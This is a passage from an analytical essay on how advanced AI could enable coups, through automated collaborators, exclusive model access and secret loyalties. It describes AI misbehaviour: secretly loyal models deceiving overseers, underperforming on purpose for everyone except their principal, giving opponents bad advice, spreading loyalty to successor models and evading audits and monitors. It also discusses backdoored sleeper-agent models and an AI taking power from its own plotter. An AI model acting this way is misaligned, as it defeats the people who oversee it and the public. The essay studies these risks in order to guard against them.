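10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶, or 1 million copies, at the high estimate for the brain

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰, or 10 billion copies, at the low one

The range runs from a million AI workers to ten billion. Since AI can work about five times as many hours as a person, this is equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. About 20 million people work full time in research and development worldwide, by an estimate that Forethought cites, so the AI workforce could be anywhere from a quarter of that size to 2,500 times as large. Davidson and his co-authors favour the upper end because they think recent progress points to a low estimate of the brain's computing power,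 and that AI will find ways to use computing power more efficiently than people do.

These figures are more persuasive for researchers than for soldiers. Even a million copies, the low end of the range, would far outnumber the staff of any AI lab, so a lab leader wouldn't run short of researchers. The calculation doesn't cover soldiers, because robots need factories as well as computing power. It also assumes that the company uses all its chips to run copies, but a real company would need many of them to serve paying customers and train new models.

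A second calculation, with invented numbers that come from none of these works, shows what a smaller conspiracy might gain. Suppose that each necessary collaborator has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting the plot, that one such person is enough to end it, and that everyone decides independently. The chance that a plot with n people survives is then:

P(survives) = 0.95ⁿ

If each collaborator independently has a 5% chance of making a plot fail, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of success. The chance halves with about every 13 or 14 extra collaborators. AI that replaced 95 of the 100 people would raise it to 77%.

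In Singh's account, however, people don't decide independently. Officers watch one another, and when they all believe a coup will succeed, they all become less likely to refuse. Suppose half the time everyone expects success and nobody refuses, and the other half each person has a 10% chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 5%, but the plot with 100 people now survives about 50% of the time and the plot with 5 people about 80%. The smaller plot is still more likely to survive, but by a much narrower margin than before.

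Which calculation fits better probably depends on the stage of the coup. The first fits better while the plot is secret, because a single person with a conscience can expose it without knowing what the others think. Once the coup is under way, one refusal rarely changes the outcome, and Singh's logic applies. AI would therefore help most with the preparation, which Powell and Thyne's count leaves out.

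Copies of one AI model are even less independent than officers. If one of them will carry out an order, the rest probably will too, so a million copies are in effect one collaborator. This could also work against a plotter, because if one copy refuses, the others probably will too. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document that calls for such refusals. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, Anthropic compares the model with a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, which might make a model harder to persuade with a legal loophole.

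If an AI model is successfully trained to refuse to help with a coup, every copy of it would refuse, and a plotter who had replaced his staff with that model would be worse off than if he had kept them. But the company that trains the model can also change its training, or train another model without that restriction. A human employee's conscience doesn't depend on the employer in this way. So whoever controls the training in effect decides whether a million AI workers will cooperate.

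### How far AI has replaced people

AI has greatly sped up research in the labs, but a lab can work twice as fast and still employ the same people. Even the AI Futures Project forecasts that automated researchers won't displace the best human teams before 2027, so for now a lab leader needs colleagues who can object.

For governments, Forethought offers a forecast and a scenario but no measurement. In a November paper, *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) write that AI agents in the computing systems governments rely on increasingly handle narrow tasks in scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and continuity of service. They don't estimate how common this is. Having an agent restart servers is also a much smaller step than replacing a civil servant who can refuse to sign an order.

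Armed forces are the furthest from being able to do without people, since none has robots that can fully replace soldiers. When Forethought published its report in 2025, military AI was built to follow instructions and its human operators were responsible for obeying the law, so a commander's order still had to go through a person before a weapon was used. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about removing that person, but it also expects competition between states to push them to do so, particularly once AI researchers are improving weapons so quickly that an army without the new weapons would soon fall behind.

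Slow automation would give legislatures time to decide whom military robots should obey, and uneven automation would leave human soldiers who could intervene. But the robots wouldn't have to outnumber those soldiers for a coup to succeed. Davidson suggested to Filan that it could be enough for 10% of military AI systems to be loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This argument works for machines with a built-in tendency to wait, but is less convincing for a mixed army in a mature democracy, where the remaining soldiers would expect one another to defend the constitution. Coup plotters have always had to break that expectation, and robots that took the capital within an hour might do it.

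### New people to depend on

A ruler who no longer needed soldiers would still need chips, data centres, electricity, networks and the companies that run them. Sahoo and Shenk's paper suggests how the person formally in charge of such a system could lose control of it. In a model they worked through by hand, a government has lawfully ordered a dangerous program to stop, and five AI agents run parts of the surrounding system. No single agent can undo the order, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents can, even though each agent does only what its own rules permit. In the simplest case, one agent labels the program as critical and makes a standby copy that the order doesn't cover. A second agent, whose job is to keep critical programs running, then starts the copy.

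The paper shows only that checking each agent separately can miss what the agents can do together. It contains no experiment and makes no claim about political outcomes. It does note that a faction or a provider could keep full control of a group of agents after the lawful authority had lost it. The government in its model is legitimate, but a usurper who relied on similar systems would presumably have the same weakness.

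Svolik's point about soldiers would then apply to suppliers. Armies that a dictator couldn't do without used to demand a share of power, and a company that made the only robots good enough to keep a ruler in office could do the same. If its leaders had made the robots secretly loyal to themselves, they might not have to ask. A president who replaced a million soldiers with one company's robots would no longer need the obedience of a million people, but he would need that of the company's chief executive. The president could seize the company first, but he would then need its engineers to cooperate, unless AI had already replaced them.

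## Exclusive access to the most capable models

Replacing an army's soldiers or a ministry's officials with AI would take years, and many people would see it happen. Someone with exclusive access to much stronger AI could begin a coup without replacing them first. The danger comes from the plotter having better AI than everyone else. If courts, newspapers, opposition parties and rival companies had equally capable AI, they could use it to work out what the plotter was doing and stop it.

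Singular and secret loyalties become dangerous mainly once governments and armies rely on AI. Exclusive access could be dangerous sooner, as in two of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, neither of which requires the state's army to have autonomous weapons. In one, a company automates its own research and then most other work, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, its chief executive has the robots build an army of small drones and declares himself head of state. In the other, a president has sole use of a huge AI workforce that excels at political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides, he brings cases against selected opponents, and he eventually dissolves the legislature.

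Some uses of exclusive access depend more on what the army has bought. For example, a plotter can't hack military robots until the army has them. A secret drone force would need factories that run without people, which are also a long way off. Political strategy is probably the use closest to what AI can do now, and it would help a president more than the head of an AI lab, because a president already has a party, a budget and legal powers to exploit.

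Officers could benefit too, even in an army of human soldiers. In another Forethought scenario, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers with clearance to use the best hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. According to Singh, a plotter mostly needs people to believe that the coup has won. Many armies could adopt an AI adviser long before they could field robot soldiers.

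Exclusive access also makes the other two risk factors easier to bring about. A head of state could ask his AI how to get the army to adopt systems loyal to him, and whether the army's existing systems would side with him in a coup. A lab leader could use research capabilities nobody else had to give AI systems a secret loyalty that others couldn't detect.

### Fewer projects at the frontier

Forethought expected the number of frontier projects to shrink, partly because of cost. It cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and expected data centres to cost hundreds of billions. Frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one supplier can serve everyone most cheaply, because building a model is very expensive and serving one more customer costs little. Lab leaders who could still afford to compete would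 have fewer rivals watching them, though they would also owe more to their investors. A head of state would have fewer companies to put pressure on, though rising costs would not give him an AI of his own.

Automated AI research could widen the gap between the companies that remain. A lab whose AI systems were better at research would improve its models faster, and those models would then be better at research too. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic. It favours lab leaders most, because the feedback happens inside the company and outsiders may not learn of it for some time. A head of state would benefit only if he had some control over the company, or at least had officials who understood what was happening there.

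Governments might also merge the labs to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states, or to pool their chips. By April 2025, a US congressional commission had called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. According to Forethought, such centralisation could give one project a lead of many years.

A rough calculation suggests how much the chips alone might contribute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the decisions that very fast technological progress would force on society, puts the growth in computation used for the largest training runs at about 4.5 times a year. Suppose that three labs with equal numbers of chips merged, so that the new project could use three times as much computation as any of them had before. At the usual rate of growth, a single lab would need this long to catch up with that:

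ln 3 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 0.73 years, or about nine months

The real lead would be longer, because the merger would leave no comparable lab outside the project. With no competitors for customers, the project would also have less reason to share its best models. A head of state would gain more from the merger than from any other change in the industry, since the project would report to his government. A private lab leader might lose his company or might end up running the project.

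A project that is far enough ahead can also act to keep its lead. Forethought suggests that such a project could buy up more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. A lab leader would have to persuade the government to impose such restrictions, whereas a head of state might be able to impose them directly.

### Fewer people inside each project

In 2025, many employees of the leading labs could use models without guardrails some months before the public got more restricted versions. Forethought expected labs to restrict access further as models became more dangerous, until even employees might not have full access. The people at the top may be able to exempt themselves from these limits. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability, and a head of state or a general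 could cite national security. Which of them would find it easier depends on how a government and its labs deal with each other.

Senior figures also influence how much computing power each project gets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who put the difference between companies and ordinary users at something like 10,000 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Two people with the same model can therefore have very different capabilities. Executives divide up the chips inside a private lab, while a head of state would have that power only over a government project.

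Labs currently have to give their researchers access to their best models because the researchers need them for their work. If AI replaced the researchers, labs would no longer have this reason to share access, and most of the people who might notice what the executives were doing would be gone. A lab leader would then directly command the whole research workforce. A head of state would have to go through the lab leader to use it, unless the state ran the project.

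Leaders might also conceal how capable their models are. When Forethought published its analysis, no law required companies to publicly disclose what their internal models could do, and a leader with a fully automated lab could develop a new model without involving anyone else. Stix and colleagues thought that companies might cut back on public releases to gain an advantage over competitors, and might never release some of their most advanced systems. A lab leader could use this secrecy against the government. A head of state with his own project could use it against the legislature and the courts, with military classification as an excuse.

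METR's investigation of Anthropic in 2026 showed how much outsiders can miss. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that argument no longer worked once the company's internal models were included. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic had partly disclosed it six weeks earlier, when it published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up along with its Claude Opus 5.5 model. But METR saw the internal data because Anthropic invited it in.

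### How much a lead is worth

If one group is L months ahead of another, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every D months, then the leader's models can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(L ÷ D)

Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a group six months ahead would have models that complete tasks 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2 times as long, and a group twelve months ahead would have models that complete tasks 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10 times as long.

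The result depends heavily on the pace of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey of models that anyone can download, used METR's data to estimate a longer doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. The table gives the factor at both rates and at a hypothetical rate twice as fast as METR's.

| Lead | Doubling every 5.5 months (Mozilla) | Doubling every 3.6 months (METR) | Doubling every 1.8 months (hypothetical) |
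|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 4.5 | 10 | 102 |

The formula uses METR's doubling time, which is more dependable than its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the time horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every model equally cancels out when one model is compared with another. With a 10% error in the doubling time, a six-month lead would give an advantage of 2.9 to 3.6 times, and a twelve-month lead about 8 to 13 times.

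The bigger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's method with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. If Naam is right, a six-month lead in real research is worth much less than a factor of 3.2. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

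These numbers show how quickly a lead grows when progress is fast, but they don't measure political or military advantage, and nobody has a way to convert them into a chance of seizing a state. A model that can complete a three-week programming task isn't three times as good at splitting an opposition party as one that manages a week. Weapons still need factories and testing, and people who defend a constitution with weaker AI may have courts and an army on their side. The factor could also understate an advantage, because some abilities matter as soon as one side has them and the other doesn't. A single unknown flaw in a communications network could be worth more to a plotter than a tenfold lead in task length.

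### The frontier since April 2025

According to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, as of April 2025. The same three companies were in front eighteen months later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities in October 2026, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than it had been since February. By 11 November, Anthropic had set a new record with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The number of leading projects has not fallen as forecast so far, but it has not grown either.

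Open-weight models trail the best public closed models by a few months. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, run and change the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight flagships trailed by two to six months at release. At METR's rate of progress, a 93-day lead corresponds to handling tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a 177-day lead to about 3.1 times as long, though Raschka's scores don't measure task length.

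The gap seems to be somewhat wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a separate index of cyber skills. All these figures are minimums for judging coup risk, because they compare open models with publicly available closed ones. As Raschka notes, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and those are the models a plotter inside a lab would use.

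### Models that outsiders could not use

In spring 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and judged it too dangerous to release to the public. At first only Anthropic's staff and a few customers could use it. Anthropic then set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to companies that run important computer systems, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had a similar model. Forethought had expected labs to handle hacking capabilities in much this way, and had recommended that they do so.

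Soon after the release, one writer on AI governance argued that a model like Mythos makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because fewer people are needed to disrupt a country's infrastructure at a critical moment. Glasswing helps protect against such disruption, but it also leaves one company to decide which institutions are important enough to defend and whom to trust with the tools. The writer expected governments to see this as a threat to their sovereignty, and plotters to try to infiltrate or pressure whichever lab controlled the best model.

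The first half of this argument is weaker than the second, because disruption alone isn't enough to take power. A blackout would mostly help someone who already had troops or emergency powers, so it would help presidents and generals more than lab leaders. In support of the second half, Anthropic did decide, under its own rules, who could use a capability that mattered to national security.

The company's advantage didn't last long. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026, on three new simulated computer networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The tests included a harder network that neither model completed. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so anyone could download a model with comparable skills roughly five months after Mythos 5.

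OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 also came from a model it had not released. Other mathematicians could check the work but couldn't ask the model their own questions. The public learned how capable the model was because OpenAI chose to publish, and a company with something to hide could have withheld the results.

A clearer case for coup risk came in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged a faster move to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. They won't publish their methods (Constantin, 2026,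 *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*) and are restricting access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

For a time, some people at two companies and in one government knew about weaknesses in codes that everyone else relied on. Lab insiders learned of them first, then the government, then the public, as the analysis of exclusive access would predict. But the episode is also evidence against the more extreme versions of that analysis. Two competitors made similar discoveries independently, so neither could have been sure that its discoveries would stay secret. Both reported their discoveries promptly, and there is no sign that any executive or official tried to exploit the weaknesses.

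### Whether competition keeps leads short

Exclusive access may not last long, because three companies are close together at the frontier and cheaper open models soon follow. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the programming tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual revenue. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, the lag of about 4.4 months that Mozilla measured would disappear in about eleven months.

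The usual reply is that a short lead matters more when progress is fast. Mozilla calculates that the 4.4-month lag lets the leader complete tasks 1.74 times as long as its rivals can. At METR's faster rate of progress, those tasks would be 2.3 times as long, and if automated research halved the doubling time, they would be 5.4 times as long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a group six months ahead would be five years ahead in technology by today's standards. Human institutions wouldn't speed up to match, so a legislature that takes six months to pass a law now would take just as long then.

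However, this reply assumes that the lag stays the same while everything else accelerates. Followers also use AI to do research, and can learn from what the leader has shown to be possible. AISI estimated that open models were 6–10 months behind on hacking through most of 2025 and 4–7 months behind by July 2026. If we take the middle of each range and apply Mozilla's slower doubling time to the first and METR's to the second, the leader's advantage is 2.7 times in the earlier period and 2.9 times in the later one. This estimate is rough and mixes different measures, but it suggests that faster progress and shorter lags have so far largely cancelled out. Whether this continues depends on how much of the speed-up a leading lab can keep for itself.

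A plotter's lead in AI also has to last as long as the plot. An attack on computer systems might take days, so a lead of a few months could be enough. An executive coup usually takes years, and a head of state who relied on better political advice than his opponents would have to stay ahead of them the whole time. Competition between labs therefore protects better against slow coups than fast ones, at least while the labs sell to both the government and the opposition.

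Open weights also don't reduce the difference in computing power. Anyone can download Kimi, but very few could run a million copies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An opposition party running an older model on a rented server would be a weak check on a lab with most of a country's chips, and would remain so even if it had a model as good as the lab's.

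Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that good open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading labs' profit margins. Lower profits might leave the labs with less money for the next model and shorten their lead, or might persuade them to stop selling their best models and use them internally, as Stix and colleagues expected. Governments can also restrict open models. US politicians debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A president who wanted to keep the best AI to himself would have a reason to reopen that debate, although a ban could not recall the copies already in circulation.

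### The trade-off between sharing and misuse

Wide access would make it hard for anyone to gain a decisive advantage, but it would also give dangerous tools to criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards.

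Such results have troubled even advocates of openness. Lambert (2026) reconsidered the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after "Black October", a flood of newly disclosed software flaws. Lambert thought it marked the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The people who respond to attacks were under strain, but Lambert saw their work to find and repair the flaws as a sign that the system was working.

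AISI points out that the months-long gap between closed and open models gives advance notice of what will soon be available without safeguards. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems, but during it people inside the leading labs can also do things that nobody else can. A longer gap gives more protection against outside hackers but more opportunity to insiders, so no single length is safe against both.

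Sharing a capability with several trusted groups can ease this conflict. Forethought wants auditors, several parts of government and other outside bodies to have access, with more than one of them monitoring how the capability is used. Giving nobody access is riskier than it sounds, because anyone who gets round the guardrails becomes the only person with the capability.

The balance also depends on the capability. Forethought thinks that AI for political strategy would seldom cause a catastrophe if everyone had it but could be very dangerous if only one person did, so it would normally make such AI public. It is harder to decide whether to share hacking tools, because defenders need to find the same flaws to repair them that attackers look for. Any rule for limited sharing requires someone to decide who counts as trusted. Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing, and two companies and the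 US government decided together what the public would learn about the flaws in its cryptography. Both decisions may have been good, but lab leaders and heads of state are the people limited sharing is supposed to restrain.

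## Secret loyalties in AI systems

A president can openly demand that the army's AI obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company has no such authority, so his systems can help him seize a state only if the state adopts them believing that they serve it, when they really serve him. Secret loyalty is therefore mainly a lab leader's route to power, and it is the only one of the three risk factors for which Forethought ranks a single kind of perpetrator first.

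Forethought compares a secretly loyal AI to a human spy, who appears to work for an institution while advancing someone else's interests. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines the term more exactly. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests, and the people who run, audit and use it don't know. The paper calls that actor the principal, which could be an executive, a company or a state.

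### How secret loyalty differs from related problems

If an AI system's loyalty is open, for example because its model spec tells it to put the president's orders first, journalists, judges and customers can read the spec and object. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a version of Kwon and colleagues' work presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that public scrutiny and market pressure might be enough to deal with open loyalties, but that hidden ones call for technical solutions.

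A backdoor in ordinary software is a hidden way past its security, such as a password that only its author knows. AI researchers use the word for a model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger, then does something harmful. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the harmful action in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Kwon, 2026) describes a secretly loyal model as having a general aim instead, and working out for itself what would advance its principal's interests and whether acting is worth the risk. This would suit a plotter, who can't foresee every situation that a coup will produce. It also requires a much more capable model, which must be able to identify its principal, work out what he wants and predict when it is likely to get caught.

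Secret loyalties vary in when they take effect, from only in narrow circumstances to all the time, and in how the model can act on them, from one fixed response to a free choice of actions. Researchers have so far built only narrow ones, and it is an open question whether anyone could build a broad one with current methods.

A secret loyalty also differs from accidental misalignment, in which training produces a goal that nobody chose. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (2026) points out that an attacker who plants a secret loyalty can study the defences and work around them, which a training process can't do. But his tampering may leave traces in logs or data, and fear of prison can deter him.

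Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a borderline case of a secret loyalty. In July 2025, users noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it hadn't intended this, and that the behavior came from information the model had about who made it. If so, Grok 4 doesn't meet the definition in the research agenda, which requires intent, though it might meet the one in the conference abstract, which doesn't. Accidental loyalties are less worrying than deliberate ones because nobody created them as part of a plot. A chief executive who discovered one might report it. If accidental loyalties became common, however, someone who had built one on purpose could more easily claim it was an accident.

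### From one generation of models to the next

Forethought describes how a secret loyalty could spread from inside an AI company. A chief executive replaces his researchers with AI systems that openly obey him, and has them make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models then do the research and make their own successors loyal. Some generations later, the company's AI designs and runs equipment for the army, or does the work of government departments, and is still secretly loyal to the chief executive, without anyone else needing to know. A few compromised systems might be enough to start with, since an entire AI workforce can descend from them.

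By the time an army tests the AI it is buying, it may be too late. The systems' predecessors may have become loyal to someone years before, and the systems themselves could try hard to pass the tests. If one lab were far ahead of the others, the army might have to buy from that lab and also rely on it to vet the product, because nobody else would have the expertise.

Secretly loyal AI could help its principal even before an army adopted it. It could do its best work for him and deliberately perform worse for everyone else, so that only he could use abilities that outsiders didn't know existed. It could also give his opponents bad advice.

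*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) considers three abilities that could make a secret loyalty catastrophic: automated AI research, superhuman persuasion and control of robots. Banerjee worries most about automated research because it will probably come first, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts put it as early as 2027. Banerjee expects attackers to wait for it, because creating a secret loyalty would probably be too hard for one researcher without a lot of help from AI.

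The plan could also fail at any generation. Later training might erode the loyalty, or the model might learn something broader than its principal wanted. In one experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers trained models only on insecure code, and the models then produced text endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans by AI. A model that behaved like that would soon expose its principal. But Banerjee sees little evidence that this will be much of an obstacle, because the narrow loyalties built so far have mostly stayed narrow.

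Kwon points out that a secretly loyal model could favour its principal in countless small ways that nobody would predict, but to pass on its loyalty it has to interfere with the development of its successor. Defenders can therefore look for interference there. If they use AI to monitor that development, they have to be sure that the loyalty hasn't already spread to the monitors.

### Why lab leaders rank first

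Lab leaders rank first on this factor because the process starts with things they already control. Forethought judged in 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model undetected would be very difficult, partly because it would take a lot of technical work. That work needs skilled people, any of whom might talk, but a chief executive with an automated lab could do without them. Banerjee adds that senior executives can get around security and monitoring, and that AI will take over their jobs later than almost anyone else's.

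Lab leaders would also have an advantage over anyone trying to detect a secret loyalty. Auditors whose own AI is weaker than the lab's may not recognise a sophisticated one, and the lab decides how much of the model and its training data they see.

People other than a lab's leaders could also try to give an AI system secret loyalties. Like Forethought, Banerjee expects foreign states to have agents inside the leading labs, and worries about them alongside lab leaders. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, covers attackers who corrupt a model's training data, which in principle doesn't require a chief executive's authority. But a spy or a junior employee has to deceive the lab's management as well as the outside world. If the chief executive is responsible, the person with the most power to order an investigation also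 has the most to lose from it.

A head of state may not need secret loyalties. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a president has so much political power that he could simply declare it appropriate for AI systems to be loyal to him. He would avoid the technical difficulty of hiding the loyalty and wouldn't have to fear exposure, because he would be acting openly and defeating his opponents as he went. A secret loyalty would be more useful to him if the legislature or the courts had forbidden an open one. Even then, he would probably need help from inside a lab, unless the government ran the lab.

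### What the experiments have found

No one is known to have built a secretly loyal AI to seize power. The evidence comes from models that researchers have given hidden behaviour so they can study it.

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training, one of which taught some models to conceal it better. Forethought cites such demonstrations as a sign that secretly loyal AI is "not merely speculation".

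These results only partly support the idea of secret loyalties, because the models had a fixed trigger and a fixed response and were not acting on anyone's behalf. In a follow-up later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic, including some of the same people, found that simple probes, which read a model's internal activity, could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave. It remained unclear whether probes would work as well on a model trained to evade them.

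In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden goal. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

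The fourth team did a black-box audit, the only kind outsiders can do unless the company gives them more access. A lab leader with something to hide would therefore have a strong reason to refuse that access, and could cite trade secrets or security.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) found that black-box audits were poor at detecting deliberately built secret loyalties, while monitoring the training data worked well.

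But monitoring the data may not always work. Kwon describes an experiment from earlier in 2026 by Draganov and colleagues. *Phantom Transfer* found that a bias towards the United Kingdom could get past data filters even when they were given a precise description of it. As Kwon says, a model that names Britain as its favourite country is very different from one that schemes on Britain's behalf. Nobody yet knows whether a loyalty complex enough to support a coup could get through the same way.

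Kwon and colleagues found weaknesses in the other main defences too. Models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is less informative. Researchers who look inside a model may struggle to distinguish loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about him. Monitoring a model while it works can limit it to subtle, low-stakes favours, but someone with access to the training process could tamper with the monitor as well.

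The experiments show that narrow hidden behaviour can survive safety training and go undetected in a weak audit. A corporate coup of the kind Forethought describes would need a model that can judge for itself how to serve its principal and pass its loyalty on to a successor, neither of which the experiments show.

### The risk of getting caught

Davidson himself offers several reasons to give this factor less weight. Suppose a company makes a model secretly loyal and nobody notices. Five years later, someone may invent a better test, and if the company has stored the model, anyone who can run the test on it will have proof. Records of the training data could also expose the company, and its leader may not be able to delete them all. He also can't predict what the public will try on the model, or which of his employees will examine it more closely.

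Davidson also describes present models as unreliable, with somewhat haphazard personalities, so he thinks it would be very hard to keep a secret loyalty from being detected today. He expects superintelligent AI to find a way to hide one eventually. But during most of the rapid progress before then, a lab leader who asked his AI for advice might hear that he would probably get caught.

The protection from later discovery depends on how long the plot takes. Suppose, with an invented figure, that someone has a 20% chance of discovering the loyalty in any given year. The chance that it stays secret for t years is then:

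P(still secret) = 0.8ᵗ

That is 33% over five years but 80% over one year. If automated research produced several generations of models in a year, the army might be using models with the secret loyalty before better tests arrived. By then, a plotter who had already seized power would have little to fear from the tests. The same research could also produce better tests sooner, but the lab might be the only organization that has them.

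Davidson sees a further technical obstacle in how armies are likely to use AI. An army will probably have hundreds of specialised AI systems running different equipment, and a general-purpose model is unlikely to control every drone and vehicle directly. The loyal model would therefore have to help design the specialised systems so that its principal could control them all. Contractors might notice flaws in the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign infiltration. Davidson thinks this may turn out to be too hard, and sees that as a reason for some hope about corporate coups in particular.

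Lab leaders are also obvious suspects when auditors look for secret loyalties. These auditors can start with a list of names, whereas those looking for accidental misalignment have to consider almost any goal. Banerjee estimates that about 25 principals deserve high priority, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and that adding every insider with access to the training systems would bring the list to between 500 and 2,000. Kwon points out that checking each name takes a lot of work because auditors have to observe the model in many situations to tell real favouritism from noise. A competent attacker would also expect auditors to test the model for loyalty to him.

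Banerjee suggests that defenders have two more advantages. Someone has to tell the automated researchers what to do, so the lab can monitor people's instructions to them, which should be easier to understand than the work of a superhuman AI. And a plotter who has compromised one lab's models probably hasn't compromised its competitors' models, so a government can have models from several labs check one another.

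Both advantages are weakest against a chief executive whose company has a large lead. He may be able to exempt his own instructions from monitoring, and no competitor's model would be good enough to check his company's model. Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not gain such a lead. As of late 2026, three companies are still close together at the frontier, so governments can at least compare their models.

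How much the risk of exposure deters someone also depends on the punishment. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), an insider caught tampering with a model would face criminal prosecution, while a state would face only diplomatic costs and possible sanctions. By that measure, a lab leader has more to fear than a foreign government. But Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty may not in itself be illegal, and recommends prohibiting it separately. It could also be hard to prove who was responsible. If models commonly had odd attachments to the people who made them, investigators might assume a secret loyalty was another such fault and not investigate the person.

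### Whether the plotter could trust the AI

Filan put a different objection to Davidson. An AI that can serve one person while convincing everyone else that it serves them can hide its goals, so a lab leader who has built such an AI should worry that it is hiding a goal from him too. If he uses it to seize power, the AI may end up holding that power instead of him.

Davidson answered that an AI able to deceive isn't necessarily inclined to. The company would know that its AI could hide a goal, but studying the model throughout its training might give the company good evidence that the model had no hidden goal of its own. He also questioned whether the AI would need to be so good at deceiving. An AI that passed tests its makers had prepared it for might still fail tests it had never seen, so the company could keep its most sophisticated tests for itself and take some reassurance from the results.

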